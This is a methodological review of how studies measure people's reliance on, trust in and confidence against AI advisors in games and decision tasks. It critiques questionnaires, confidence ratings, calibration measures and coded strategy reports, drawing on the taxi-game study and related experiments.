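Both of Hood's measures have flaws. Three of the four rating items are opinions about the agent, so the gap between the two measures may reflect the difference between liking an advisor and using it. The behavioural measure is the distance between a person's count and the agent's, with no count taken before the person saw the suggestion. The agent's count was a random number centred on the correct answer, so anyone who counts carefully will tend to land near it even if they ignore it. This coincidental agreement could hide a real difference in reliance.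 People without a choice also dropped out far more often, with 45% finishing compared with 89% of those who had one.

Another of Hood's experiments used better questions. In it, 157 people looked at posters for imaginary films and decided whether to produce them after getting a recommendation from an AI agent. The three reliance items were all about the person's own decisions: the recommendation "informed my choice", "I accepted" it, and it "gave me an idea whether to produce the movie". People who scored higher on these items did accept more recommendations. This is what one would expect if the wording matters, but the task was also different, so the wording may not be the reason.

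In all these experiments, each text, photograph or poster was a separate problem. Remembering is harder for players of a grid game, because their moves form a continuous route and the advice changes along the way.

### Asking about trust instead

Some researchers ask people about trust to try to predict who will follow advice. Whether this works seems to depend on how close the question is to the decision.

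*Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) tested a questionnaire only distantly related to the decision participants faced. Its 12 items come from research on online shopping and concern trust in other people, for example whether "most folks keep their promises". Participants filled it in before a simulated reconnaissance mission, in which a robot entered each building first and then recommended whether to put on protective gear. The gear always worked but took a little time to put on. Participants who met a threat without it died in the game and lost far more time than putting it on would have taken.

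Gurney and colleagues compared the questionnaire with a very simple alternative, which was whether the person followed the robot's first recommendation. They had three datasets:

| Participants | Buildings | Later compliance if the person followed the first recommendation | Later compliance per extra point on the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 198 online workers | 3 missions of 8 | 9 points higher | no clear difference |
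| 53 military cadets | 8 missions of 15 | 4 points higher | no clear difference |
| 148 online workers | 1 mission of 45 | 12 points higher | 5 points lower |

The last two columns are in percentage points. A single decision predicted players' behavior better than the twelve-question questionnaire did in all three datasets, and in the third the questionnaire's predictions were in the wrong direction. The questionnaire also did not predict players' first decisions.

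Early behaviour wasn't a strong predictor either. In the third dataset, adding the first decision raised the share of variation explained from 4% to 12.5%. Among the cadets, compliance over the whole first mission had no clear relation to later compliance, perhaps because they got a different robot each time. Predicting compliance also isn't the same as measuring reliance, because a cautious player who always wears the gear will comply with every recommendation to wear it, early and late, without listening to the robot. The player's choices affect the clock and their experience of the robot, but unlike moves on a grid, they don't lead to different buildings.

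This counts against replacing the taxi question with a general trust scale, but not directly against the question itself, which asks about a specific advisor and comes after the game. Gurney and colleagues also warn against taking a single item from an established scale, because tests of the whole scale don't show that one item works by itself.

*Adjust for Trust* asked people to rate their trust after every problem, so the question came much closer to the decision. The ratings predicted what people did the next time they disagreed with the AI. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

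Across the study's three settings, the correlation between trust and switching to the AI's answer ranged from 0.80 to 0.95. The researchers first pooled everyone's answers at each level of trust, then correlated the levels with the switching rates. Pooling removes most of the noise, so these correlations can be much higher than those across individual decisions. For example, if people switch 30% of the time when their trust is low and 60% of the time when it is high, with equally many decisions of each kind, the pooled correlation is perfect, but the correlation across individual decisions is only about 0.3. Pooling also mixes differences between people with changes within a person. Some people may trust the AI more and switch more than others throughout the session, even if neither their trust nor their switching changes.

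Even so, a rating given just before a decision carries some information about it. A grid study could borrow the idea by pausing every four moves to ask how far the player has been following the advice. Players would have less to remember, and researchers could see whether their answers changed after the advisor made a mistake. However, players who expect the question may start thinking about their answer while choosing their moves.

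### Influence that leaves no match in the log

The best argument for self-ratings is that advice can influence people who don't take it. Examples are the charger-board player who treats "right" as a hint and goes around the top, and the bidders in Elmalech and colleagues' study who improved on the advised bid. The slot-machine players hardly ever switched when they saw a suggestion, but some suggestions changed what they chose a few pulls later. In each case, counting how often choices matched the advice would understate its effect.

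Researchers can detect such influence from behaviour if they have a group that plays without advice, but this shows only the average effect, not which players were influenced or on which moves. Players may be able to report this themselves, and there is some evidence that logs can't easily replace their answers. *Adjust for Trust* tested several ways of inferring people's trust from the record of their interactions, and none could reliably identify the moments when trust was low or high.

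None of these studies compared players' reports of influence on their later choices with a baseline, so it is unclear whether players notice such influence. A person can absorb an idea from an advisor and soon think of it as their own, or credit the advisor with a plan they already had.

The taxi question is also badly worded for this purpose, because "follow" suggests moving to the blue square. A player who used the advice only as a hint about where demand was rising would probably answer that they hadn't followed it much. An item like Hood's "gave me an idea", alongside a count of advised moves taken, would let such a player report this use. It would also identify the opposite case, a player who landed on the blue square ten times out of twelve but says they never learned anything new from the advice.

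## Confidence ratings: do players think they chose better than the advisor?

A player who overrides the advice may be certain of having found a better move, or may just want to see what happens. Neither the log nor a rating of how far the player followed the advice distinguishes these cases. The taxi questionnaire therefore also asked players who hadn't always followed the advice how confident they were that they had chosen better. Schleibaum and colleagues report no results for this question in their paper, but its wording and the results of other studies show what the researchers could and couldn't have learned from the answers.

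### A question that only some players can answer

A player who follows the advice on all twelve steps has no overrides to judge. Suppose every player takes the advised move with the same probability on each step. At an agreement rate of 75%, about 3% of players would follow the advice every time, so 27 of the 28 could answer the question. At 95%, more than half would follow it every time, and only 13 could answer. If one type of explanation raised agreement that much, the average confidence ratings for the two versions of the game would come from largely different groups of people.

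The average can then rise even though nobody has become more confident. Suppose ten players override the advice with LIME, and five answer 2 while five answer 4, for an average of 3. With ADESSE, the five unsure players follow all the advice, so only the other five are counted. They still answer 4, so the average rises to 4. This rise could be mistaken for evidence that ADESSE made people more confident in their own choices.

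Researchers can avoid this by comparing only players who overrode the advice in both trials, but a similar problem then arises within each player. Someone might override the advice six times with LIME and twice with ADESSE, and the two ADESSE overrides are probably the ones they felt surest about. A study should therefore report how many people answered and how many overrides each answer covers.

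A low answer is also ambiguous. A player might choose 1 because they think the advised moves were better, because they think there was little difference, or because they don't know. A two-sided scale would separate the first two, with "the advised moves were much better" at one end, "my moves were much better" at the other and "about the same" in the middle. Researchers could also ask all players, including those who never overrode the advice, whether they or the advisor would score higher playing alone.

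### Two beliefs in one answer

Relative confidence depends on what players think of their own choices and on what they think of the advisor's. Suppose two players rate both on a scale from 0 to 10:

| | Own choices | Advisor's choices | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced player | 9 | 7 | +2 |
| Beginner | 4 | 2 | +2 |

The experienced player and the beginner might give the same answer to the taxi question for different reasons. The experienced player respects the advisor, while the beginner thinks the advisor is hopeless and might change their mind after a good explanation. Separate ratings would show this difference, and everyone could give them.

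The drawback is that the difference between two ratings is noisier than either rating. If both ratings vary equally across players, the reliability of the difference is

(average reliability of the two ratings − correlation between them) / (1 − correlation between them).

If each rating has a reliability of 0.8 and the two ratings have a correlation of 0.5, the reliability of their difference is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The difference is less reliable than either rating because subtracting removes what the ratings have in common but keeps the random error in both.

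General ratings also can't replace questions about particular moves. A player may believe the advisor is better overall and still be sure it was wrong to send them away from a cell full of waiting passengers.

### Trust and self-confidence in a simulated plant

The comparison between trust and self-confidence comes from research on industrial control. Lee's 1992 doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators could use three automatic controllers or do the same work by hand, and they repeatedly rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. Lee and Neville Moray, who supervised the dissertation, published a journal paper with the same title in 1994.

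The simplest version of the idea is that operators choose automatic control when their trust exceeds their self-confidence, and manual control when it doesn't. Lee used a time-series model, which also allows for habit and for differences between people. In simplified form, a model of this kind is

use now = φ × use before + β × (trust − self-confidence) + personal bias + noise.

Here φ measures how strongly operators stick with what they were doing, and β measures how strongly they respond to the gap between the two ratings. An operator with a large positive bias may leave the controllers on automatic even when the gap is slightly negative.

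In the second experiment, the model accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in the use of the three controllers. This is a close fit, but the percentages include the contribution of the personal biases, so they don't show how much the gap explains by itself. A third experiment with different faults gave similar results, and the biases matched operators' general attitudes towards automation. In the fourth, operators checked a controller more often when they didn't trust it. A taxi study could test for a similar pattern by recording how often players open ADESSE's lists of inputs before they decide.

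Other results from the same plant don't fit the simple rule. In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992), very few operators switched to automatic control when disturbances made manual control harder, and some kept manual control until the plant failed catastrophically. Operators did switch to manual when faults disabled automatic control. Perhaps those who kept manual control through the disturbances hadn't lost confidence in themselves, in which case the rule could still be correct, but self-confidence would be a poor guide to ability. Or perhaps they had lost confidence and still preferred to be in charge, in which case the rule would be wrong.

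There is also some reason for caution about the wider line of research. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a failed 2021 attempt to replicate a related study of trust by Muir and Moray, which also used a simulated pasteuriser. That study has a lot in common with Lee's, but the replication didn't test Lee's results on self-confidence.

An operator also makes a different kind of choice from a taxi player. The operator decides, mostly from general impressions, whether to run part of the plant manually for a while, whereas the taxi player sees exactly what the advisor would do next and can reject that one move.

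### Trusting the advisor and ignoring it

People can be confident in their own knowledge of a game and still trust an advisor. *I Can Do Better Than Your AI* (Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues, 2019) found that people who thought they knew a game well trusted the advisor more but followed it less.

The study's 529 participants played the Diner's Dilemma, in which three diners repeatedly eat together and split the bill. Each orders a cheap hotdog or an expensive lobster. In any single round, lobster earns the player more points whatever the others order. But if everyone orders lobster, each diner gets 13.33 points, compared with 20 if everyone orders a hotdog. The other two diners were simulated and usually copied the player's previous order, so each choice affected the next round, as in a grid game. Participants played three games of 55 to 60 rounds each. An advisor called the Dining Guru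 recommended the dish expected to earn more points in the long run, but players saw the recommendation only if they moved the mouse over it.

Schaffer and colleagues used three items to measure how familiar players were with games of this kind, but didn't ask how confident they were. They also tested players' knowledge of the rules and the best choices with eleven questions. Players who reported more familiarity scored lower on the test (a correlation of about −0.30) and made fewer optimal choices.

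People whose reported familiarity was one standard deviation higher rated their trust in the advisor 0.24 standard deviations higher, but they followed its advice 0.29 standard deviations less, or about 7 percentage points. Test scores had no direct effect on following advice. People who did well on the test kept better track of the game, and those who did followed the advice slightly more. So this study doesn't support the idea that people override advice because they really are more skilled.

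Schaffer and colleagues offer two explanations. Players may have exaggerated their trust to please the researchers, or they may have thought that the advice was good but that they could do even better. The second explanation is about relative confidence, so a question like the one in the taxi study would have tested it directly.

Carelessness could also produce this pattern. Someone who ticks high numbers without much thought will report high familiarity and trust, do badly on a test, and click through the game without looking at the advisor. The researchers removed people who gave the same answer to every item, but deliberately kept other inattentive participants.

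On average, people followed the advice in only 33% of rounds, but rounds in which they didn't look at it probably counted as not following it. With only two dishes to choose from, even players who ignored the advisor would match its advice more often than that. People who reported more familiarity looked at the advice less often, so many of them may have never asked for it rather than rejected it. Taxi players always see the advice because the blue square is always there.

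Explanations raised the rate of following advice only among the quarter of participants who reported the least familiarity, from about 30% to about 40%. Among the quarter who reported the most familiarity, explanations had no clear effect on following but made players less aware of what was happening in the game.

On average, ignoring the advisor was a mistake. Players made the best choice in 59% of rounds. The advisor would have made it in 78% of rounds with no added errors and in 60% in its worst version.

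### Did the player really choose better?

To find out whether a player's confidence is justified, researchers have to score the overrides. The gain from an override is

gain = Q*(s, a′) − Q*(s, a),

where a is the advised move, a′ is the player's move, and the star means that the values don't come from the advisor, since by its own Q-values no override can ever gain anything.

For example, a player might override the advice three times and rate their confidence at 4 out of 5. This example uses invented advisor estimates, which must all be zero or negative.

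| Override | Gain by the advisor's Q-values | Gain by independent values |
|---|---|---|
| First | −1 | +2 |
| Second | −2 | −1 |
| Third | −3 | −4 |

All three overrides were worse than the advice according to the advisor's values, but one was better according to the independent values, under which the three together lost 3 points. If the points on the scale are evenly spaced from 0% to 100%, a rating of 4 means 75% confidence, whereas only 33% of the overrides were better than the advice even by the independent values.

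That looks like overconfidence, but three overrides are too few to be sure. A player who chooses better than the advisor 75% of the time would still succeed at most once in three overrides about 16% of the time. Researchers could pool data from many players to see whether people who answer 4 tend to be overconfident.

Counting the overrides that were better can also give a different answer from adding up the points they gained or lost. With gains of +5, −1 and −1, the player would again be right only once but would end up 3 points ahead. "I chose better" would be true of the result but not of most of the moves, so a questionnaire should ask either how many overrides were better or whether the overrides raised the score.

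In the taxi game, researchers could estimate the independent values by simulation. They would restore the game to the moment of the override, make the advised move, and play to the end, repeating this many times. Then they would do the same with the player's move and compare the average totals. Each simulation should stop after the twelfth step, because the player's game ended there.

Simulation takes many runs when luck affects the totals. If totals vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, roughly the spread in players' scores, researchers would need about 1,800 runs per move to estimate a gain with a standard error of half a point. They would need fewer if the same passengers appeared in both sets of runs.

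Researchers also have to decide how the simulated player moves after the override, which can determine whether the override counts as a gain or a loss. In the two-choice game from Dieckow and Murena, the advisor recommends going right, and an inexperienced player goes left for a certain 0.5 points. With perfect play afterwards, going right is worth 1 point, so the override loses 0.5. But after going right, this player would choose at random at the second choice and earn 0 on average, so the override gains 0.5. Simulating perfect play tests whether the player found the better move in principle, while simulating the player's own style of play tests whether the move was right given what they would have done next. Studies should report both results if possible.

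### People who overestimate their results

A study of logic problems by He and colleagues linked overestimating one's score to rejecting the AI's advice. After each set of six problems, people estimated how many they had got right with the AI's help, and the researchers compared these estimates with the real scores.

| On the first six problems | Underestimated their score | Estimated it correctly | Overestimated it |
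|---|---|---|---|
| Right final answers | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 70% | 69% | 59% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 50% | 53% | 32% |

He and colleagues conclude that an illusion of competence makes people rely too little on AI. The differences are large, but rejecting advice could itself have caused the overestimation. For example, two people might both expect to get four problems right. On one problem, both start with a wrong answer and then see the right one from the AI. One person switches and ends up with four right answers, so their estimate is correct. The other keeps the wrong answer, ends up with three, and counts as having overestimated, although both were equally confident.

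The AI was right on four of the six problems, so refusing its advice usually lowered people's scores and made overestimation more likely. The people who overestimated were also the worst at keeping a right first answer when the AI was wrong, which we wouldn't expect if they stubbornly trusted themselves. This is consistent with how the researchers formed the groups, because giving in to wrong advice also lowers the final score. A better test would be to ask people how confident they are in their first answers before they see any advice, and compare this with how many of those answers are right.

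Half the participants also got a tutorial on four further problems, which gave the correct answers and explained their mistakes. Among the 87 people in this group who had misjudged their first score, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 problems to 1.14. Accuracy on the next six problems rose from 46% to 51% among those who had overestimated their score, though this could be chance, and fell from 73% to 55% among those who had underestimated it. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial may have led the underestimators to overrate their ability compared with the AI's.

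A simpler explanation is luck. People who score higher than they expect have often been lucky, and their next score will tend to be lower with or without a tutorial. Likewise, people whose first estimate was far off will tend to be closer on the second. The tests behind these results compare the same people before and after the tutorial. Comparing them with people who also misjudged their first score but got no tutorial would separate the tutorial's effect from luck. Across all participants, the tutorial made no significant difference to results on the second set.

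### What happens to confidence during the game

Taxi players answer the confidence question after twelve steps, when they have seen their rewards. A player who made a poor override but happened to find a passenger straight away may remember the override as a success. Players never see what the advised move would have earned. Their answer is partly a judgement of the results, so it may not show how sure they were when they chose.

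Players who don't learn which move was best can still judge the advisor by how often it agrees with them. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, proposed that people give more weight to agreement and disagreement when they are sure of their own answer, since someone who is certain they are right must think that anyone who disagrees is wrong.

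In their first experiment, 46 people judged which of two boxes contained more dots. Each time, they gave an answer with a confidence rating, heard advice from a simulated human advisor, and gave a final answer with a new rating. Half of them learned whether they had been correct. Both groups could tell more reliable advisors from less reliable ones, so people can learn something about an advisor without feedback.

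The method has a built-in error, though. With two options, a player who is right with probability p and an advisor who is right with probability q, independently, agree with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

If a player is right 70% of the time and an advisor is right 90% of the time, they will agree on only 66% of decisions. A player who judges the advisor's accuracy by how often they agree will therefore rate the advisor as slightly worse than themselves, although it is much better. Weighting agreement by the player's confidence reduces this error only if people are more often right when they feel sure. If the player and the advisor tend to make the same mistakes, they agree more often and the advisor seems better than it is.

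The same thing could happen to a taxi player. An unjustified override lowers their opinion of the advisor, which makes them more confident in the next override. By the time they answer the questionnaire, their relative confidence may depend heavily on a mistake they made at the start.

An advisor that displays its own confidence may also change how confident people are in themselves. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, based on details such as age, education and occupation. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and another 40 alone, and rated their confidence in each. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its average confidence was 80.4%. Participants working alone were right about 64% of the time.

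In the second stage, people's average confidence in their own predictions moved closer to the AI's, and it stayed closer in the third stage, without the AI. The shift was smaller when people learned after each prediction whether they had been right, and in that group the third stage did not differ significantly from the first. People's accuracy didn't change between the stages.

Players' confidence can shift towards the advisor's, which affects any measure based on the gap between the two. Suppose a player's confidence rises from 70% to 76% after they watch an advisor that is usually 80% confident. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 4, even though the player has learned nothing about the task. Of the 270 participants, 201 were already overconfident but less confident than the AI, so a shift towards the AI's confidence made them more overconfident.

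The experiment had no group that worked through all three stages without an AI, or with a less confident one. Most people started below 80%, so some of the rise in their confidence could have come from practice. Li and colleagues point out that some people who started above the AI became less confident, which counts against this explanation. An AI with an average confidence of 60% would be a stronger test, because most people should then become less confident if the AI's confidence affects theirs.

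The results on advice are also mixed. Among people who used the AI as an advisor, those whose confidence matched their accuracy less well missed more chances to correct a wrong answer, but they were also less likely to abandon a right one. Most of them were overconfident, so both results suggest that they stuck to their own answers more. This was a mistake more often than not, because the AI was better at the task.

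### When a player's confidence is worth listening to

A player's confidence helps a decision only if it contains information that the advisor's confidence doesn't. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested this with a card game and 703 participants. In each of 24 rounds, the game drew a card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Players saw 21 of the cards, guessed the colour of the drawn card and rated how likely it was to be red. Then they saw the AI's estimate and could change their answers.

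The researchers call human and AI confidence aligned if red is at least as likely whenever the player and the AI are both at least as confident in it. Li and colleagues measured alignment differently, as how close the player's and the AI's average confidence levels are. A player who is always 10 points less confident than the AI can still be perfectly aligned with it in the card game.

In an example of poor alignment, the AI gives red a 60% chance for each of two piles. One pile is 70% red, but most of its visible cards are black, so the player says 40%. The other is 50% red, but most of its visible cards are red, so the player says 70%. The AI is correct on average, but the player is more confident of red in the pile where red is less likely. The alignment error is the largest such reversal in the actual chance of red, here 70% − 50% = 20 percentage points.

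Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez controlled alignment in three groups by choosing which cards to show. The largest alignment error was 0.20 in the worst-aligned group, and 0.10 and 0.06 in the other two. The AI's estimates were equally accurate in all three groups, but players whose first guess was wrong were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end up with the best guess in the two better-aligned groups than in the worst-aligned one.

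Part of this gap comes from the choice of cards. In the worst group, the AI's estimate was also on the wrong side of 50% for some of the piles that misled the player, so the AI couldn't correct the mistake. In the group where the researchers pushed the visible cards away from the AI's estimate, the AI favoured the right colour whenever the cards were misleading. The result shows that an advisor is more useful when it doesn't share the player's errors, but it is weaker evidence of how well people weigh their own confidence against the AI's.

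In a fourth group, the researchers adjusted the AI's estimates using data on how confident earlier players had been. The adjustment cut the largest error from 0.20 to 0.12 but improved final guesses by only about 2 percentage points.

### Asking at every step

The card and dot experiments collected a rating for every decision, before participants knew the result. The taxi study could have done the same by asking players, between choosing a move and seeing the reward, how likely their move was to be better than the advised one.

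Such ratings can reveal differences that a single answer hides. Suppose two players make the three overrides from the earlier example:

| Override | Real gain | First player's confidence | Second player's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +2 | 100% | 50% |
| Second | −1 | 75% | 75% |
| Third | −4 | 50% | 100% |

Both players have an average confidence of 75%, so both might answer 4 at the end. But the first player was surest about the good override and least sure about the worst one, while the reverse was true of the second player. One way to score them is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each rating and the truth, counting a better move as 1 and any other as 0. Lower is better. The first player gets 0.27 and the second gets 0.60. An explanation that turned the second kind of player into the first would be very useful, but the taxi questionnaire would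 have shown no change.

With many overrides, researchers can also check calibration, which is how well confidence matches the share of choices that were better. They group the overrides by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that gained points. They then average the differences, giving larger groups more weight. If ten overrides have a confidence of 80% and five gained points, while another ten have a confidence of 60% and six gained points, the differences are 30 and 0 percentage points and the calibration error is 15 percentage points. Li and colleagues used this measure for income predictions, where each answer was clearly right or wrong. In a grid game, the measure depends on having good independent values for the moves.

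It would be better to ask the confidence question on randomly chosen steps, whether or not the player followed the advice, than after every override. If it came after every override, players would soon learn that they could avoid it by clicking on the blue square. On steps where they followed the advice, the question could be how sure they are that the advised move was better than any other. The answers would also identify players who follow advice they think is wrong, a group the taxi questionnaire has no question about.

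## Written strategy reports: what players say they were doing

Players who follow advice they think is wrong can say so if the questionnaire includes an open question, like the one about strategy in the taxi study. Their answers can also reveal what rating scales miss, such as a player's rule for when to override the advice, a misreading of the display, or a goal other than a high score.

These are three invented answers from taxi players who used ADESSE:

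| Invented answer | What it reveals | Pattern it predicts in the log |
|---|---|---|
| "I took the blue square unless a cell right next to me looked busier." | A rule for overriding | Overrides only on steps where a neighbouring cell has a higher supply-and-demand index than the advised cell |
| "I headed for the red areas because most customers were there." | A misread heatmap | Overrides that lead to cells with a lower index than the advised cell |
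| "I wanted to see as much of the city as I could." | A goal other than the score | Few repeat visits to a cell, and an override whenever the advice is to stay put |

All three players could have overridden the advice on six of twelve moves and given the same answers on both rating scales. The second player has the colours backwards but might not notice, because the heatmap also uses dark red for cells where passengers are waiting but no taxis are available. If many players made this mistake, a low rate of agreement with ADESSE would reflect confusion about its colours more than unwillingness to take advice.

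### Turning answers into data

Researchers usually analyse such answers by sorting them into categories called codes. They read all the answers, list the codes, and write a definition and an example for each. The code "misread display", for instance, might cover any statement about a colour or symbol that contradicts the instructions. An answer can get several codes or none.

Two people code every answer independently. They shouldn't see the log, because a coder who knows a player scored badly may be quicker to find a mistake in the player's answer.

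Next, the researchers measure how well the coders agree. A simple percentage can mislead, because two coders who rarely use a code will agree on most answers just by leaving it out. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

This has the same form as the formula for acceptance probability, which removes coincidental matches between player and advisor. Suppose the taxi study produced 56 answers, two from each player. For each of two codes, the coders disagree on 12 answers, and each coder alone applied the code in six of them.

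| | Common code | Rare code |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders apply it | 20 | 2 |
| Only one coder applies it | 12 | 12 |
| Neither coder applies it | 24 | 42 |
| Observed agreement | 79% | 79% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 76% |
| Kappa | 0.57 | 0.13 |

The coders agree on 79% of answers for each code, but for the rare code this is barely better than chance. Of the 14 answers that at least one coder marked with the rare code, both marked only two. "Misread display" may well be rare, so a study should report kappa for each code separately.

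The coders then discuss their disagreements, tighten the definitions and code the answers again. The study should report the agreement from before the discussion, since afterwards the coders may agree only because one persuaded the other.

The last step is to compare the codes with the logged moves, so the log must include what the display showed at each step. Suppose the first invented player overrode the advice on three of twelve moves, and their stated rule correctly predicts, for ten of the twelve moves, whether they followed the advice. Guessing that they always followed the advice would be right for nine, so researchers should check whether the rule predicts the overrides in particular.

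Another test is to give the written strategy to a stranger, have them play from the same positions, and see whether they make the same moves as the player. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) describes a similar experiment in which strangers sorted items by rules that other people had written down while learning a concept. The strangers' sorting matched the writers' closely but not perfectly, which suggests that the writers knew somewhat more than they wrote. A vague answer such as "I tried to be efficient" would fail this test because a stranger wouldn't know where to move.

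### Two studies that coded free text

In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2025), 81 people watched an agent cross a grid world, predicted whether it would go up or down, and then wrote why they thought so. Some saw the researchers' "experiential" explanations, which use sentences such as "going up feels safer" to describe what attracts or repels the agent. Others saw a heatmap, average Q-values for the two routes, or no explanation.

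Three of the researchers independently coded every answer by the kind of information it mentioned, such as objects, rewards, the goal or the agent's earlier behaviour. They initially agreed on 75.6% of the codes and resolved the rest through discussion. In the experiential group, 71% of people mentioned the kinds of information their explanation contained, compared with 21% in the heatmap group and 28% in the Q-value group.

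This comparison favours explanations in words, because people could be coded as referring to rewards just by repeating what they had read. "Safer", for instance, was one of the researchers' examples of such a reference and also appeared in the experiential explanations. The predictions are better evidence that people understood the agent. In the experiential group, 86% got both scored predictions right, significantly more than the 55% who did so without an explanation. The experiential group did not do significantly better than the groups given heatmaps (63%) or Q-values (67%).

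In a second experiment, Alabdulkarim and colleagues used a game similar to Minecraft but replaced its pictures with unrelated ones, so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew. Some participants made up stories to make sense of the game. One decided that the grey ducks were "evil robot ducks", and others thought the agent wanted a pet lizard or crab. People readily supply motives when asked for an explanation, so a coherent strategy report doesn't prove that the player had a strategy.

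*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) analysed 240 explanations from 30 people. Each person watched an agent play the strategy game StarCraft II and explained its behaviour eight times. The researchers split the texts into small pieces and tagged them with ten codes, including action, cause, goal and time. They reread the texts several times to look for concepts they had missed, but report no measure of agreement between coders.

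People most often mentioned the agent's actions and features of the game. The next most common references were to time, especially to later actions that the current one would make possible, such as building barracks to train soldiers. A code for plans like this would be useful in the taxi game, because a player who writes "I crossed the city to the station and waited there" may have overridden the advice five times in a row for a single reason. A step-by-step analysis of the log would treat those overrides as five separate decisions.

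People in both studies explained an agent's behaviour or their predictions of it, so researchers would need to adapt the codes before using them for players' reports of their own strategies.

### Inferring strategies from moves alone

Parakh and Feigh inferred players' strategies from their moves in their naval game. Each player divided five aircraft between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's, with one advisor for defence and one for offence. Players had 30 seconds for each decision while the game kept running. An aircraft lasted at most two minutes after launch, so a player who sent all five at once had none left for later. Players saw the final score only at the end, when it was hard to tell which decisions had caused it.

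Parakh and Feigh gave each of the 26 players' six games one of six labels:

- Risk-seeking games put most of the aircraft into attack.
- Loss-averse games put most of them into defence.
- Balanced games got one of three labels, depending on whether the player sent defenders late and gradually, immediately and all at once, or something in between.
- Erratic games were those in which the player sent defenders when there were no enemy aircraft in the area.

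Balanced games also got a separate label for an early or late attack.

The defence advisor favoured sending aircraft immediately and all at once, but games with late and gradual defence tended to have higher scores, so players had to override this advisor to do well. Parakh and Feigh observed that the timing of the attack mattered less. After bad games, however, players often left their defence unchanged and attacked later instead. The researchers concluded from this that players tended to blame one of the advisors.

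Their main statistical support is an interaction between attack timing and the game's result (χ²(1) = 9.18, p = 0.002). They interpret it as showing that a bad result affected how often players changed when they attacked. They separately observe that defence timing mattered more to the score, but they report no test of this.

There is also reason to doubt that the interaction measures changes in timing. The published estimates and standard errors imply the following numbers of games, all from cases where the player kept the same defence strategy in the next game:

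| | Bad result | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked early | 11 | 4 |
| Attacked late | 2 | 10 |

A likelihood-ratio test on these four numbers gives 9.18, which matches the published value. The numbers seem to include both players who changed their attack timing in the next game and players who kept it. The same calculation for the analysis of overall strategies accounts for about 120 of the 130 pairs of consecutive games, even though many players didn't change their strategy.

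If this is correct, the significant result means that early attacks were associated with bad results and late attacks with good ones. Players who attacked later after a bad game may then have correctly learned that waiting works better. Early attacks may also have been more common in the hard games, where players usually did badly. Either way, the claim that players who kept their defence often switched to a later attack after a bad game is based on at most 11 cases.

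Players moved towards more cautious strategies after very bad games than after very good ones (p = 0.043), but the difference was not significant when the researchers included less extreme games (p = 0.135).

The labels are a further weakness. Parakh and Feigh designed them by hand and reduced up to seven minutes of decisions to a single label. They don't report whether a second person would have labelled the games the same way. The labels also can't show what players were thinking. A player who sent defenders when no enemies were nearby counts as erratic, but may have been expecting an attack.

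The players' own answers could have helped, but Parakh and Feigh acknowledge that they didn't examine them. After every game, a questionnaire let players describe, for each advisor, a moment when following its suggestion exactly might have made them lose or, if they had followed it, what they would do differently next time. At the end, it asked whether they had worked out a strategy for winning and invited them to explain.

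Parakh and Feigh therefore base their conclusion about blame on the moves alone, which have more than one explanation. A player who attacked later might have written "the offence advisor made me attack too soon" or "I had nothing left to defend with". The first answer blames an advisor, while the second is about poor defence, which players supposedly overlooked. Parakh and Feigh themselves suggest that players may have delayed the attack to keep aircraft in reserve.

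### Do people know why they chose?

Even a clear answer may be wrong about what caused a choice. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected them. Nisbett and Wilson admit that people in some of their studies may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish.

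Their explanation is that people who give reasons for a choice often consider what would plausibly lead someone to choose that way, rather than remembering how they made it. In one experiment, people read a job applicant's file and judged her on several qualities. The researchers varied details such as her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee during the interview. The readers then said how each detail had affected their judgements. Other people, who never saw the file, predicted how such details would affect their own judgements.

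The two groups gave very similar answers, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. Both were highly accurate about what affected judgements of the applicant's intelligence. But the readers' accounts of what made them like her correlated at −0.31 with the real effects. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

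Ericsson and Simon reply that people can report what they were paying attention to, if researchers ask soon enough and ask about specific thoughts. Reports go wrong when researchers ask about something people never noticed, or ask a general question after many trials, which encourages people to theorise. Someone who never thought about the order of the stockings has no memory of its influence to report.

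The two sides disagree about an older experiment by Maier, in which people had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When Maier set one cord swinging as if by accident, people soon thought of turning it into a pendulum, but fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even after persistent questioning. Some had also seen a useless hint beforehand, and they all credited that one instead. Nisbett and Wilson think this casts doubt even on the reports that correctly mentioned the swinging cord. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step mentioned the hint. People who experienced the solution as a single step may have had no intermediate thoughts to remember.

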